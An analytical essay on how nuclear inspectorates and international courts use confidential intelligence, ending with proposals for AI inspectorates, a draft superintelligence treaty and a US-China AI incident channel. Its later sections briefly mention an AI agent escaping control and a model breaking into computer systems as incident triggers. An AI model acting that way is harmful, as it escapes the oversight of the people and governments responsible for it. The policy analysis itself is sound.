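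Common Dreams contrasted this with the agency's apparent lack of interest in the missing security markings on the Iranian papers. The comparison is fair, but the Iranian papers were harder to check. Niger's government had plenty of ordinary letters for comparison, and its ministers' names were public. Only Iran could supply genuine papers from a secret Iranian programme, and it denied that the programme existed. The Niger letters were also remarkably bad forgeries. The Niger case shows that the agency would check documents and report an unwelcome result, but not that it would have caught a careful forger with access to real Iranian names and projects.

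### Russia's objection

The argument about intelligence at the IAEA goes back to 1991, when inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden. Blix, then director general, told the board that the agency would be a "paper tiger" if it used only what Baghdad told it. Maslov and Ustinov describe his proposal for two specialists, reporting directly to him, who would receive information from governments and advise him whether to use it. Western countries supported him. Many developing countries feared that the agency would turn into another Interpol, working from the files of national intelligence services. In February 1992 the board reaffirmed that the agency could obtain additional information and visit additional locations. It didn't act on Blix's call for members to hand over what they knew about violations, but the practice developed anyway.

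The use of national intelligence became controversial again in 2012, when the International Atomic Energy Agency was extending its "State-level concept", under which it plans inspections around a country's nuclear activities as a whole. Russia called the approach "intelligence-driven", a play on the agency's own term, "information-driven". According to Hibbs, Moscow worried that bad information could give the United States and its allies cover to interfere in countries friendly to Russia. Moscow also had reasons to be resentful, since it had learned late about the plant near Qom, and the explosives expert in Iran had once worked in the Soviet weapons complex. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Soltanieh, went further and told the board that Western countries wanted access to the "national security domain" of developing countries.

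A leak that November helped their case. Officials from a country critical of Iran gave the Associated Press a graph of a calculated nuclear explosion, which the agency had apparently already seen. Within days of its publication, outside physicists noticed that its figures were wrong by several orders of magnitude. Either a forger or an Iranian student could have made the error, so it didn't settle whether the graph was genuine. But the public would never have heard of the error if the graph had stayed confidential.

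The IAEA held six technical meetings with member states in the first seven months of 2014 and then put its assurances in writing. It promised that the new approach would give it no additional rights over any state. It would plan inspections using a closed list of six technical factors, such as a country's nuclear facilities and its record of cooperation. Staff would thoroughly analyze every piece of information before acting on it, and auditors from outside the safeguards department would periodically check its procedures. The director general would keep the board informed about the use of third-party information, including any credible sign of weapons work.

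These promises about care and supervision are useful, but they don't give an accused state the right to see a document or prevent the agency from basing a conclusion on evidence it can't disclose.

Russia wanted something closer to that. As Maslov and Ustinov explain it, the agency should take third-party information into account in planning inspections, and especially in drawing conclusions, only if its staff are ready to defend it in open discussion with member states. Western governments dismissed the idea as micromanagement. It is quite reasonable for conclusions, and close to what Rauf wants. For planning, it would badly endanger sources, because inspectors would have to explain to all member states, including the inspected one, why they had picked Hall 4. Governments with an engineer to protect as a source would then stop sending tips.

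Inspectors often used intelligence to decide where to look in Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria, but in most of these cases the board's finding of non-compliance had other support. Romania's new government asked the agency to inspect what the old regime had done. Libya announced its own programme after talks with Britain and the United States, and the agency's own samples contradicted North Korea's declaration. The two diplomats also claim, citing these six cases, that third-party information was the basis for almost all the board's findings of non-compliance, which overstates its role.

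### How criminal courts handle it

War crimes prosecutors also depend on governments that won't reveal their sources, but they have to prove their case to judges, against a defendant who could go to prison. Under Rule 70 of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a government could give the prosecutor information in confidence, solely to help find new evidence. The prosecutor could keep the information and its origin secret for as long as the government wished. To use it in court, the prosecutor needed the government's consent and had to show it to the accused first. The judges could not order the government to produce more, but they could exclude the evidence if using it would make the trial unfair.

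Wesley Clark, the American general who had commanded NATO during the Kosovo war, testified under this rule against the former Serbian president Slobodan Milošević in December 2003. The United States had representatives in the courtroom, limited the subjects Clark could discuss, and had time to request cuts before the court released the transcript. Milošević still heard all the testimony and cross-examined Clark on the permitted subjects.

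Article 54(3)(e) of the International Criminal Court's statute similarly lets the prosecutor promise not to disclose material that he obtains in confidence and solely to generate new evidence. But Article 67(2) obliges him to give the defence anything that tends to show innocence. The two provisions conflicted in the court's first trial, that of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader accused of using child soldiers. The prosecutor had collected more than 200 documents that might have helped the defence, most of them from the UN, under promises of secrecy. He couldn't show them to Lubanga or, for the most part, to the judges.

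On 13 June 2008 the judges halted Lubanga's trial before it opened. They found that the prosecutor had routinely used the confidentiality provision to gather evidence, although it was meant for obtaining leads. They ordered Lubanga's release, but he stayed in custody during the appeal. In October the appeal judges upheld the halt but reversed the release order. They accepted that the court must respect a promise of confidentiality and so couldn't disclose the documents against the supplier's wishes. But they held that the trial judges must be able to read the documents and decide whether a fair trial was possible without disclosure, perhaps by using summaries or having the prosecutor concede certain facts. The UN and the other suppliers agreed to let the judges see the material. The trial opened in January 2009, and the court convicted Lubanga in 2012.

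No supplier had to reveal its sources to the public, and a judge assured the defendant that nobody was hiding evidence that could clear him. This arrangement caused a delay of about seven months.

### What an inspectorate could borrow

The easiest rule to copy is the Yugoslavia tribunal's separation of leads from evidence. An inspectorate could use a secret tip to choose sites and prepare questions, but its formal findings could cite only evidence that the accused state had had a chance to examine. If the CIA refused to release its report on the pump works, the finding would have to rest on the concrete bases and the sample results. The IAEA already works roughly like this when it can enter a building. A written rule would have required it in 2011 to separate what its own staff had established from what an unnamed state had told it, which would have answered much of Kelley's complaint.

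An inspectorate could also adopt the prosecutor's duty to disclose evidence that helps the accused. Suppose the engineer had mentioned that the director spoke of making centrifuges for medical isotopes. The supplier would be tempted to cut that sentence, and the inspectorate might leave it out of its questions. The duty would require the inspectorate to tell the state, without identifying the engineer, that it had some information pointing to a peaceful use, and to ask the supplier whether it had removed any such information.

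A court's independent judge is harder for an inspectorate to copy. At the IAEA, the same secretariat collects and assesses the evidence, and then a board of governments votes. No independent person with access to the whole file checks whether the finding would stand without the secret evidence. A small panel could do this, perhaps a retired judge and two weapons scientists from countries on different sides of most disputes. It would read the withheld material, count how many separate origins it had, and report only whether the finding stood without it. The Lubanga case suggests getting the supplier's permission before the accusation is public, because the supplier has little reason to agree afterwards. An inspectorate should therefore refuse any tip it wants to use in a finding unless the supplier first agrees that the panel may read it.

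This would let more people see a tip, which a careful supplier wants to avoid. The panel could wait until inspectors had finished and look only at the few tips that a finding relied on. Even that might expose a source like the engineer too much, in which case the inspectorate should leave his report out of the finding.

Halting the case is the court remedy least suited to an inspectorate. The judges could stop Lubanga's trial because he was in custody and the crimes were in the past. But if an inspectorate dropped its questions about Hall 4 whenever a supplier refused disclosure, the centrifuges would keep running. It can instead keep asking questions and requesting access without declaring a violation. This position is honest, though unsatisfying for a board that wants an answer. The IAEA took it with Iran from 2008 until well after the annex.

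## Whether better protection leads states to share more

A government that withholds intelligence for fear of exposing its source should share more once an inspectorate gets better at keeping secrets. Carnegie and Carson's 2019 study, *The Disclosure Dilemma*, tests this on the IAEA. In their draft chapter, they predict that states will share more sensitive information, particularly about their rivals, with organisations that protect it better. They also predict that violations will then become rarer, because a government that expects inspectors to find a secret plant has less reason to build one.

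To test the first prediction, Carnegie and Carson collected new data on the intelligence that states had given to the IAEA. The catalogue entry for their *Replication Data* lists documents from the CIA's public reading room, the IAEA, the US National Archives and two research archives in Washington. To test the second prediction, they analysed what they call the full universe of nuclear proliferation cases. Their book discusses friends of the United States, such as Taiwan and South Korea, as well as rivals such as Iran.

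The comparison is between the years before and after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence. *Briefly Noted*, a review of the book in Ethics & International Affairs (2021), dates the change to the early 1990s, when the discovery of Iraq's hidden weapons programme led the agency to accept members' intelligence about one another.

In the abstract of their article, Carnegie and Carson report that stronger protection "led to greater intelligence sharing and fewer suspected nuclear facilities." These results fit the theory, but neither the abstract nor the summary of *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020), the matching chapter of their book, gives figures to show how much an inspectorate could expect to gain from better protection.

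### Tips that nobody can count

Outsiders cannot see the intelligence that a state keeps to itself, as the draft chapter acknowledges. Researchers can count the tips that states shared, but they cannot work out what proportion of the states' intelligence those tips represent. Suppose that intelligence services knew 100 things of interest to the IAEA in 1985 and passed on 10, then knew 200 in 1995 and passed on 20. The count would have doubled without governments becoming any more willing to share. This is a realistic worry, because the surprise in Iraq gave intelligence services a strong reason to look harder for secret nuclear plants.

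The count can also miss tips that governments shared. A tip passed on privately in Vienna in 1975 may be recorded only in a file that nobody has opened, whereas the agency's later reports on Iran openly mention information from member states. Missing the earlier tips would exaggerate the increase. But many recent American documents are still secret, which would hide some of the later tips and make the increase look too small.

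A fall in the number of suspected facilities is harder to interpret than a rise in tips. It could mean that governments built fewer secret plants, or that they hid them better after seeing what happened to Iraq. More tips should also increase the number of suspected facilities, at least at first. The draft chapter lists facility closures as the outcome to measure in the nuclear case. A closure is better evidence if someone knew about the plant while it was running.

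### What else changed

A before-and-after comparison can rule out causes that stayed the same. American satellites were better than almost anyone else's in both periods, so that advantage can't explain a change between them. The comparison is much less able to rule out causes that changed at the same time as the agency's handling of intelligence, and a great deal changed around 1991.

The end of the Cold War is the most serious alternative explanation. Carnegie and Carson themselves say it created the political room for the IAEA's reforms, so it could have caused both the better protection and the extra sharing. North Korea, for example, lost much of its Soviet support in those years. Washington may have felt freer to accuse it in Vienna, and might have brought the Yongbyon photographs to the agency even without the reforms. Carnegie and Carson discuss this explanation in the book, but the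 end of the Cold War and the reforms came within a couple of years of each other, so their effects are very hard to separate.

The distinction between American allies and other countries helps a little. In an invented example, suppliers give the agency 4 tips about rivals and 2 about friends in the ten years before the reforms, and 15 and 3 in the ten years after. If governments had become more open about everything, tips about friends should also have risen a lot, but they rose by only 1. If tips about rivals would also have risen by 1 without the reforms, the other 10 extra tips could be attributed to the reforms. But this holds only if nothing else made governments keener to report rivals in particular, and the end of the Cold War may have done so.

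Iraq's hidden programme raises a similar problem because it both pushed the agency to reform and frightened the governments that held intelligence. That fear would have made them value inspections more even if the agency had not improved its protection of secrets.

The agency's powers were also changing. In February 1992 its board also backed visits to additional places, which could have increased sharing without any improvement in secrecy, because a tip is worth more to the supplier if inspectors can act on it. Willingness to accept intelligence is also different from the ability to protect it. A government may have kept quiet in the 1980s because no official at the agency was willing to read its intelligence, rather than because the agency couldn't store it securely. The Additional Protocol can't explain the earliest sharing, though, because the agency adopted it only in 1997, five years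 after receiving the pictures of Yongbyon.

Cheaper satellite pictures came later still. The first commercial satellite able to show objects about a metre across was launched in 1999. When anyone can buy such pictures, a government reveals less about its own cameras by sharing similar ones. Commercial pictures may well have increased sharing after 2000, but they can't explain a rise in the early 1990s, and they do little to protect a human source such as an engineer.

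Carnegie and Carson describe how the United States at first refused to give the Yugoslavia tribunal intelligence about senior leaders. After the tribunal improved its protection for confidential information, American officials shared more, and their intelligence helped the prosecutor to indict Milošević in May 1999. But Britain and the United States publicly promised the prosecutor more evidence in April, several years after the tribunal adopted its confidentiality rule and the month after NATO began bombing Serbia. Better protection probably made the sharing possible, but the war seems to have given the two governments their reason to share.

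Both conditions matter under the theory, so the tribunal's case is consistent with it but doesn't show how much protection contributed. An organisation that became less secretive would be a clearer test. The draft chapter mentions a body for settling investment disputes whose confidentiality weakened after leaks and a crisis of legitimacy. If disclosures fell there, neither the Cold War nor Iraq could explain the drop. But those disputes involve company accounts, and leaking a firm's trade secrets is very different from exposing an informant who could be killed.

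### Rivals and friends

Carnegie and Carson don't expect states to share everything, even with a perfectly secure inspectorate. A state has little reason to report a friend, because it wants its friends to be strong and can often privately persuade them to stop a violation. In January 1988, for example, the CIA helped Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear engineer who had been informing for it, to leave the country. The United States then pressed Taiwan directly to shut down its research reactor, and Taiwan did so without the need for an IAEA vote. The case predates the IAEA's reforms, so fear of leaks could also have kept the United States from going to the agency, but it is hard to see what better protection would have added.

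Governments may also stay silent for a more public-spirited reason. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising a violation can make other states feel more threatened, which might lead a neighbour to start a programme of its own. This risk is a stronger reason to avoid publicity than to avoid telling an inspectorate in confidence. If governments still don't report their friends confidentially, friendship is probably the better explanation.

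An inspectorate's agenda tends to follow the interests of the states that inform it. According to *Ethics & International Affairs*, the United States has shared the most intelligence with the IAEA, and this has brought more scrutiny to countries such as Iran and less to American allies such as Pakistan. Pakistan is a poor example because it stayed outside the NPT, and Iran gave inspectors many other reasons to keep investigating it. A fairer comparison would be between two NPT members with similar evidence against them, one friendly to the United States and one not. People outside the intelligence services can't easily make that comparison, because those services may never have shared the evidence against the friendly state.

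Carnegie and Carson treat selective sharing of intelligence as a form of power. Political scientists call influence over what gets onto the agenda the "second face of power", as distinct from threatening or bribing people to decide a certain way. A state that supplies tips can influence whom the IAEA investigates by sending detailed intelligence about one country and nothing about another, because honest inspectors will follow the leads they have. Carnegie and Carson note that confidentiality can't prevent governments from choosing what to share in this way.

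They reply that an inspectorate still vets what it receives and can reject it, as the agency did with the Niger letters. This is a real limit, but it applies only to the tips that arrive. Suppose ten countries have secret enrichment plants, and five are friends of the main supplier of intelligence and five are rivals. If the supplier reports four of the rivals and inspectors confirm all four, every finding is correct, but the five friends continue to enrich uranium undisturbed.

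Correcting bias in what states share requires information from other sources. Routine inspections help because they don't depend on tips. Commercial satellite images also help if analysts examine friendly countries as carefully as unfriendly ones. Intelligence from states with different allies would help most. In August 1977 the Soviet Union, which had no interest in protecting South Africa, told Western governments that the country seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites then photographed the site. But few governments have satellites or spies good enough to find a hidden plant, and some of those that do may distrust the inspectorate or prefer not to strengthen it.

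### Dair Alzour

In 2007 the United States and Israel held photographs taken inside a reactor that Syria, a rival of both, was secretly building. The IAEA had been accepting intelligence for about fifteen years. Under Carnegie and Carson's theory, at least one of the two governments should have shared what it knew with the agency.

Instead, Israel bombed the site, at Dair Alzour near the Euphrates, on 6 September 2007. The United States gave the agency its intelligence only on 24 April 2008, the same day it briefed Congress and reporters. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* describes a CIA video with photographs from inside and around the building. The administration said in the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) that it was convinced North Korea had helped. The State Department's *Syria Statement* (2008), addressed to the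 agency's board, described the reactor as the same type as North Korea's at Yongbyon and suitable for making plutonium. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and President Bashar al-Assad called it a military site under construction.

An American intelligence official explained the seven months of silence by telling The Washington Times (2008) that "our first concern was to prevent conflict" in the Middle East, since publicity might have goaded Syria into retaliating against Israel. Fear for a source doesn't explain the silence very well, because a government with that fear wouldn't normally show reporters pictures from inside the building. However, the source may have become safer by April, or the Americans may have held back their most sensitive material.

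The explanations for breaking the silence were also political. Officials cited pressure from Congress and rising tension in the region, according to The Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008), while congressional aides suspected that the administration wanted to protect its nuclear talks with North Korea from critics. Nothing in these accounts suggests that officials distrusted the IAEA's ability to keep information secret, though officials who were worried about a source might not have told a newspaper.

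Israel showed Washington the photographs in the spring before the bombing, and its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President Bush to destroy the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had preferred to expose the site and demand that Syria dismantle it under IAEA supervision. Olmert refused because he wanted the reactor gone, and an inspection might have made that harder. A letter from the IAEA would have warned Syria that the site had been discovered. Syria could then have moved air defences there or hurried to load the reactor with fuel, after which bombing it would have risked spreading radioactive material.

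This is an adaptation cost, but it comes from the inspectorate acting on a tip, not from a leak. Even if the agency had guarded the photographs perfectly, it could have spoiled Israel's surprise attack by asking Syria a question. Guarding them would not have solved the problem after the bombing either, because the Americans wanted to avoid provoking Damascus and the agency's first step would have been to write to the Syrian government.

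Carnegie and Carson could answer that their theory doesn't cover this case. They acknowledge that it leaves out other motives, such as domestic politics and private bargaining between governments, and that it concerns states that want to enforce a rule through an institution. That limit is fair if they apply it before looking at what the state did. If they can attribute any withheld tip to other motives afterwards, no withheld tip could be evidence against the theory. The Dair Alzour case suggests a narrower claim, that good protection attracts tips from governments that already want an inspection.

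The failure to share intelligence about the Syrian site promptly made the inspectors' work harder. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei*, ElBaradei (2008) deplored the failure to give the agency the information in time, and pointed out that Syria had been obliged to report the planning and construction of any nuclear facility. The White House said in a statement reproduced in Daily Alert's *Syria's Covert Nuclear Activities* (2008) that after the bombing Syria had "moved quickly to bury evidence" of the reactor. By late October 2007, commercial satellite pictures showed that the building was gone, and Syria later put up another in its place.

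Inspectors reached the site in June 2008 and found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria suggested that the uranium came from Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria didn't let the inspectors return, and kept them out of three other places they wanted to see. The agency didn't conclude until May 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. The following month, the board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement. In 2024, inspectors were still taking samples at places possibly connected with the site.

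The five months' delay before the raid probably hurt the inspectors more than the seven months' delay after it. Syria had cleared the site by the end of October, so even a briefing the morning after the bombing would have given the agency only about seven weeks, and Assad was unlikely to invite inspectors to examine the rubble. In the summer of 2007, they could have asked to see a nearly finished reactor. They wouldn't have needed to find uranium, since by the American account Syria hadn't yet put nuclear material into it. Syria had no Additional Protocol in force and might well have refused, as North Korea did in 1993. But the reactor would still have been standing, and Syria couldn't have used Israeli missiles to explain it away.

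## Proposed AI inspectorates and the intelligence they would receive

As of late 2026, a government that learned of a secret AI project abroad would have no inspectorate to tell. Several countries have institutes that test AI systems, but none has the right to look for hidden projects in another country. An international AI evaluator, which would test systems for several states, has only been proposed.

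### What the testing institutes can do

The American institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department. "Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI. A June order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release, according to Cameron's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026). Companies take part voluntarily. The White House finished a framework for the tests in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework gives intelligence any role.

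CAISSI's position is also unsettled. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* adds that CAISSI has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its assessments, though Head Topics is a news aggregator, so this is rather weak evidence. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Clayton's office also settles disputes over releasing intelligence to foreigners.

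CAISSI is part of the American government, so it could presumably read American intelligence about a Chinese model if its staff had the clearances. But it can test a foreign model only if it can get access to it. In 2025, under an earlier name, it tested publicly downloadable models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It needed no intelligence to find those models, and it couldn't get a model that a government was hiding in the same way.

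Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models, mostly by agreement with the companies that make them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models for testing, but only if a company offers them in the EU. Nine countries and the EU set up a network of testing bodies that first met in November 2024, without China. Its members compare methods and run joint tests but have no right to inspect one another.

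Outside evaluators may get more access to American companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), six technology companies signed a one-page accord in September that commits them to audits and third-party evaluations. The accord is voluntary and concerns each company's own models, so an evaluator working under it could not follow a tip to another company or another country.

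### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland at which the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments did agree that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Talks about the channel resumed in spring 2026, after the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

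On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted a week later that neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

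Bessent described the alerts as warnings that either side would send about incidents involving its own models. Such a warning is close to a confession, unlike a tip, which is about someone else. If American intelligence found a hidden Chinese data centre and reported it through the channel, it would be telling China directly, with no inspectorate to check the claim or protect the source.

A government that warns another about an escaped AI agent also reveals what its own models can do and which safeguards failed. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger for using the channel. He thought each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that how long the channel lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information.

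More ambitious arrangements look distant. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as current relations allow. Xi Jinping called for more coordination on AI safety when he met Trump on 19 November, but three days earlier the United States had restricted remote access to advanced chips despite Chinese objections (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports both). China also wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

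### A draft treaty with an inspectorate

The most detailed proposal for an AI inspectorate is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. This American research group expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The agreement's fifteen articles would stop governments and companies from building it. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration, call its numbers guesses, and accept that governments don't yet have the will to adopt it.

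The treaty would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000, would have to be kept in a declared building where inspectors could monitor it. An inspectorate called the Coalition Technical Body would run the checks under an Executive Council, whose initial members would be the United States and China.

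Small groups of chips matter little because they are slow. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, while 2,000 would take about 12 days. Suppose the engineer's factory is in China and Hall 4 holds 2,000 undeclared chips instead of centrifuges. He tells the CIA, and the United States wants the inspectorate to inspect the hall.

Article X of the draft covers this kind of information. The inspectorate would have no spies of its own. Scher and colleagues think giving an international body enough spies would be unprecedented, and unnecessary because every government will be watching its rivals anyway. An Information Consolidation division would receive what national intelligence services found. It would have to protect state and commercial secrets and maintain confidential reporting channels that informants could use anonymously.

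Article X also protects whistleblowers, which it defines as anyone who in good faith gives credible information about a violation to the coalition "or a Party". The engineer would qualify by telling the CIA. The article would forbid China to dismiss or imprison him, other members would offer him and his family asylum, and anyone who revealed his identity without authority would breach the treaty. Scher and colleagues note that IAEA safeguards contain no such protection. But a government that is secretly breaking the main ban is unlikely to honor these protections for a man it regards as an American spy.

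The rules on surveillance have the same weakness. The draft's definition of national technical means includes cyber and signals intelligence as well as satellites. Members may not interfere with one another's technical means that comply with international law, and they may not hide things from them. In principle, this limits adaptation, because an inspected state that learned of a tapped line would have less freedom to block it. But suppliers most fear adaptation by states that are already breaking the rules.

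### How a challenge inspection would work

The draft borrows the challenge inspection from the chemical weapons treaty but makes it faster, and harder to start. A member can request one, or the Council can act on the Information Consolidation division's own analysis. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the country concerned must open the site within 24 hours. During that time, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The inspectorate chooses the inspectors from lists drawn up beforehand, and both the requesting and the inspected state must have approved each inspector. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit by consensus.

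The option of acting on the division's analysis is an improvement for a supplier of intelligence, because no government has to appear as the accuser. But the draft requires the requesting state to approve the inspectors, and doesn't explain who would approve them if no state had made a request.

The bigger obstacle is that the Council must decide by consensus, and its two members are China and the United States. The chemical treaty excludes the accused state from the decision, but the draft has no such rule, so China could veto an inspection of Hall 4 and the United States could veto one in Texas.

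Even without a veto, China could empty Hall 4 before inspectors arrived. The Council must consider the information behind the suspicion before it decides, so China would hear about the hall before the 24 hours began. Its officials could spend a week asking for more details while workmen cleared the building, and Article X provides for searches at the exits only after the Council has called for the inspection.

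A second route, the dispute procedure in Article XI, is even more open, because the United States would notify China of its concern at the same time as it told the Council. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain. Even if the Council approved an inspection as soon as the explanation arrived, inspectors might not enter until the sixth day, when the 12-day training run could be half finished.

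If the procedure fails, Article XII of the draft lets members take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes, as a last resort against a state that credible evidence shows to be building superintelligence. The attacker must publish a statement identifying the activities and assets it is targeting, but it need not publish its evidence. The Council would review the attack afterwards. The treaty would therefore give a supplier whose inspection request China had vetoed a lawful reason to use the engineer's report to choose a target. A Chinese official who foresaw this might let inspectors in or search harder for the engineer.

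### Everything goes to both governments

Paragraph 4(b) of Article X requires the inspectorate to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", and forbids it to filter or withhold anything. Read literally, the rule would require the inspectorate to send Beijing an American tip about Hall 4, along with whatever it wrote about the tip, including a plan to visit.

The rule would affect tips differently depending on who supplied them and whom they concerned:

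| Tip | Who would receive it | What the inspected state would learn |
|---|---|---|
| From the United States, about a site in China | Both powers | The whole tip |
| From China, about a site in the United States | Both powers | The whole tip |
| From Japan, about a site in China | Both powers | The whole tip |
| From the United States, about a site in a third country | Both powers | Nothing, unless one of them told it |
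| From a Chinese whistleblower, about a site in China | Both powers | The contents, and perhaps his name |

It is unclear whether the inspectorate would have to share the whistleblower's name, because another paragraph allows it to disclose the name only when strictly necessary. A lawyer could argue that this specific restriction overrides the general duty to share. But withholding his name would not protect him for long if his report described a room that only twelve people had entered.

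Scher and colleagues clearly didn't intend to expose informants. In their notes on Article X, they write that the division must convince intelligence services that "the risks imposed on their intelligence methods are minimal". They also suggest borrowing originator control, under which the CIA would have to consent before its report went any further. An inspectorate can't promise the CIA that control and also send everything to Beijing.

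Paragraph 4(b) seems to cover confidential tips, because its list ends with any other information relevant to compliance, and a tip about an undeclared data centre is plainly relevant. A lawyer might argue that it doesn't cover them, since the other examples are mostly products of routine monitoring, such as declarations, registers and inspection results, but an intelligence service would not risk an agent's life on that argument.

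The paragraph still serves a purpose, because neither power would trust an international director-general to decide what it may know about the other. If the inspectorate could withhold files from China, Chinese officials would wonder whether it was running a private investigation with the Americans, and UNSCOM's history would give them reason to. Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on checking compliance for themselves, and complete access makes that easier.

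The inspectorate has no intelligence service of its own, and the rule as drafted would probably leave it short of tips. The Americans would keep the engineer's report to themselves. Japan would take its tip to the United States, which could promise not to pass it on. The division might still receive tips about third countries, where the United States and China both want to stop a hidden project, but an American tip would show China how American intelligence finds data centres.

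States that supply intelligence would also have to consider that the inspectorate's staff might leak it. Scher and colleagues write that IAEA employees face criminal penalties for leaking, and suggest this helps explain why governments have shared intelligence with the agency. But Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA official, complained in 2009 that nobody could prosecute IAEA employees who leaked. A new treaty would do better to state the penalties and specify which country's courts could impose them than to rely on the IAEA's example.

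### Possible redrafts

The simplest repair is an exception to paragraph 4(b). It might read:

> Where a Party supplies information in confidence, the Coalition Technical Body shall not give it, or anything that would reveal it, to the Party it concerns. It shall give it to any other Party only with the supplier's consent.

The CIA could then report Hall 4 to the inspectorate without telling Beijing, and Japan could decide whether Washington should see its tip. China would have the same protection for its tips about American sites. The drawback is that each power would know the inspectorate might hold secret files about it.

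Publishing a count of the confidential tips to reassure governments could reveal that some had been withheld, even if their contents stayed secret. If the inspectorate announced that it held 34 tips, and China had supplied or received 30 of them, China would know that the other four had been kept from it and might well concern Chinese sites. Auditors from third countries could instead read the files and report only whether the inspectorate had followed its rules.

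The inspectorate could also delay, sending a tip to both powers only after its team had entered the site. That would make it harder to move the chips, but the security police would still get the tip and could use it to find the engineer. Delay is therefore suitable when a tip comes from a satellite photograph, but dangerous when it comes from a person.

The supplier could also give the inspectorate only an address. This needs no redraft and would keep the engineer's details out of the file. But China would still receive the address, perhaps before the inspectors set out, and the inspectorate would have little basis for deciding whether to use one of its 20 inspections there.

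None of these changes would help if China could still veto the visit. Excluding the accused from the vote doesn't work well with a Council of two, because the accuser would decide alone. The draft allows the Council to admit more members, and the rule would be much fairer with seven or nine. But it may be hard to persuade the two powers to accept it. Scher and colleagues give them the veto because they doubt that either would join without a large say.

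A quota of inspections might suit two rivals better. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles at first gave the United States and the Soviet Union 20 short-notice inspections a year each, and neither had to justify its choice among the listed sites. If an AI treaty gave each power, say, ten inspections a year at places of its own choosing, the Americans could inspect Hall 4 without showing anyone the tip or needing the Council to meet. But they would have to let Chinese inspectors into ten American buildings a year on the same terms, perhaps including a weapons laboratory, and governments have usually resisted inspections at undeclared sites for that reason.

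### Leaving intelligence to the states

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper led by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, take a different approach to intelligence. They describe six layers of verification, each of which, if fully built, could by itself show whether states were complying. Three are technical:

- security features inside the chips, which could record what the chips were used for
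- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as a data centre's power use

The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

In this scheme, intelligence agencies collect and analyse information for their own governments. A state could do this without permission and without trusting an inspectorate with its sources. But Baker and colleagues note that other states would find it hard to verify an intelligence agency's claims, which is also the problem with sanitised disclosures. If the CIA tells only the American president about Hall 4, the engineer is safer, but the president has nothing to show a government that doubts him. The scheme avoids the conflict in paragraph 4(b) but gives up the verification that an inspectorate was supposed to offer other states.

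Technical monitoring could reduce the need for tips at declared sites. If a device on the network shows that chips are doing forbidden training, the inspectorate has its own evidence and needn't mention an informant. But the device can't record anything at a hidden data centre until somebody has found the chips and attached it. Tips would matter most there, and the human source is also likely to be easiest to trace.

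Some of the six layers may fail together. Suppose that whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence would each miss a secret project half the time. If they failed independently, all three would miss it only one time in eight. But they may all depend on the same few people in Hall 4. If those people are loyal or frightened, they won't call the hotline, talk to interviewers or meet the CIA, and the chance that all three methods miss the project stays close to a half. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they feel.

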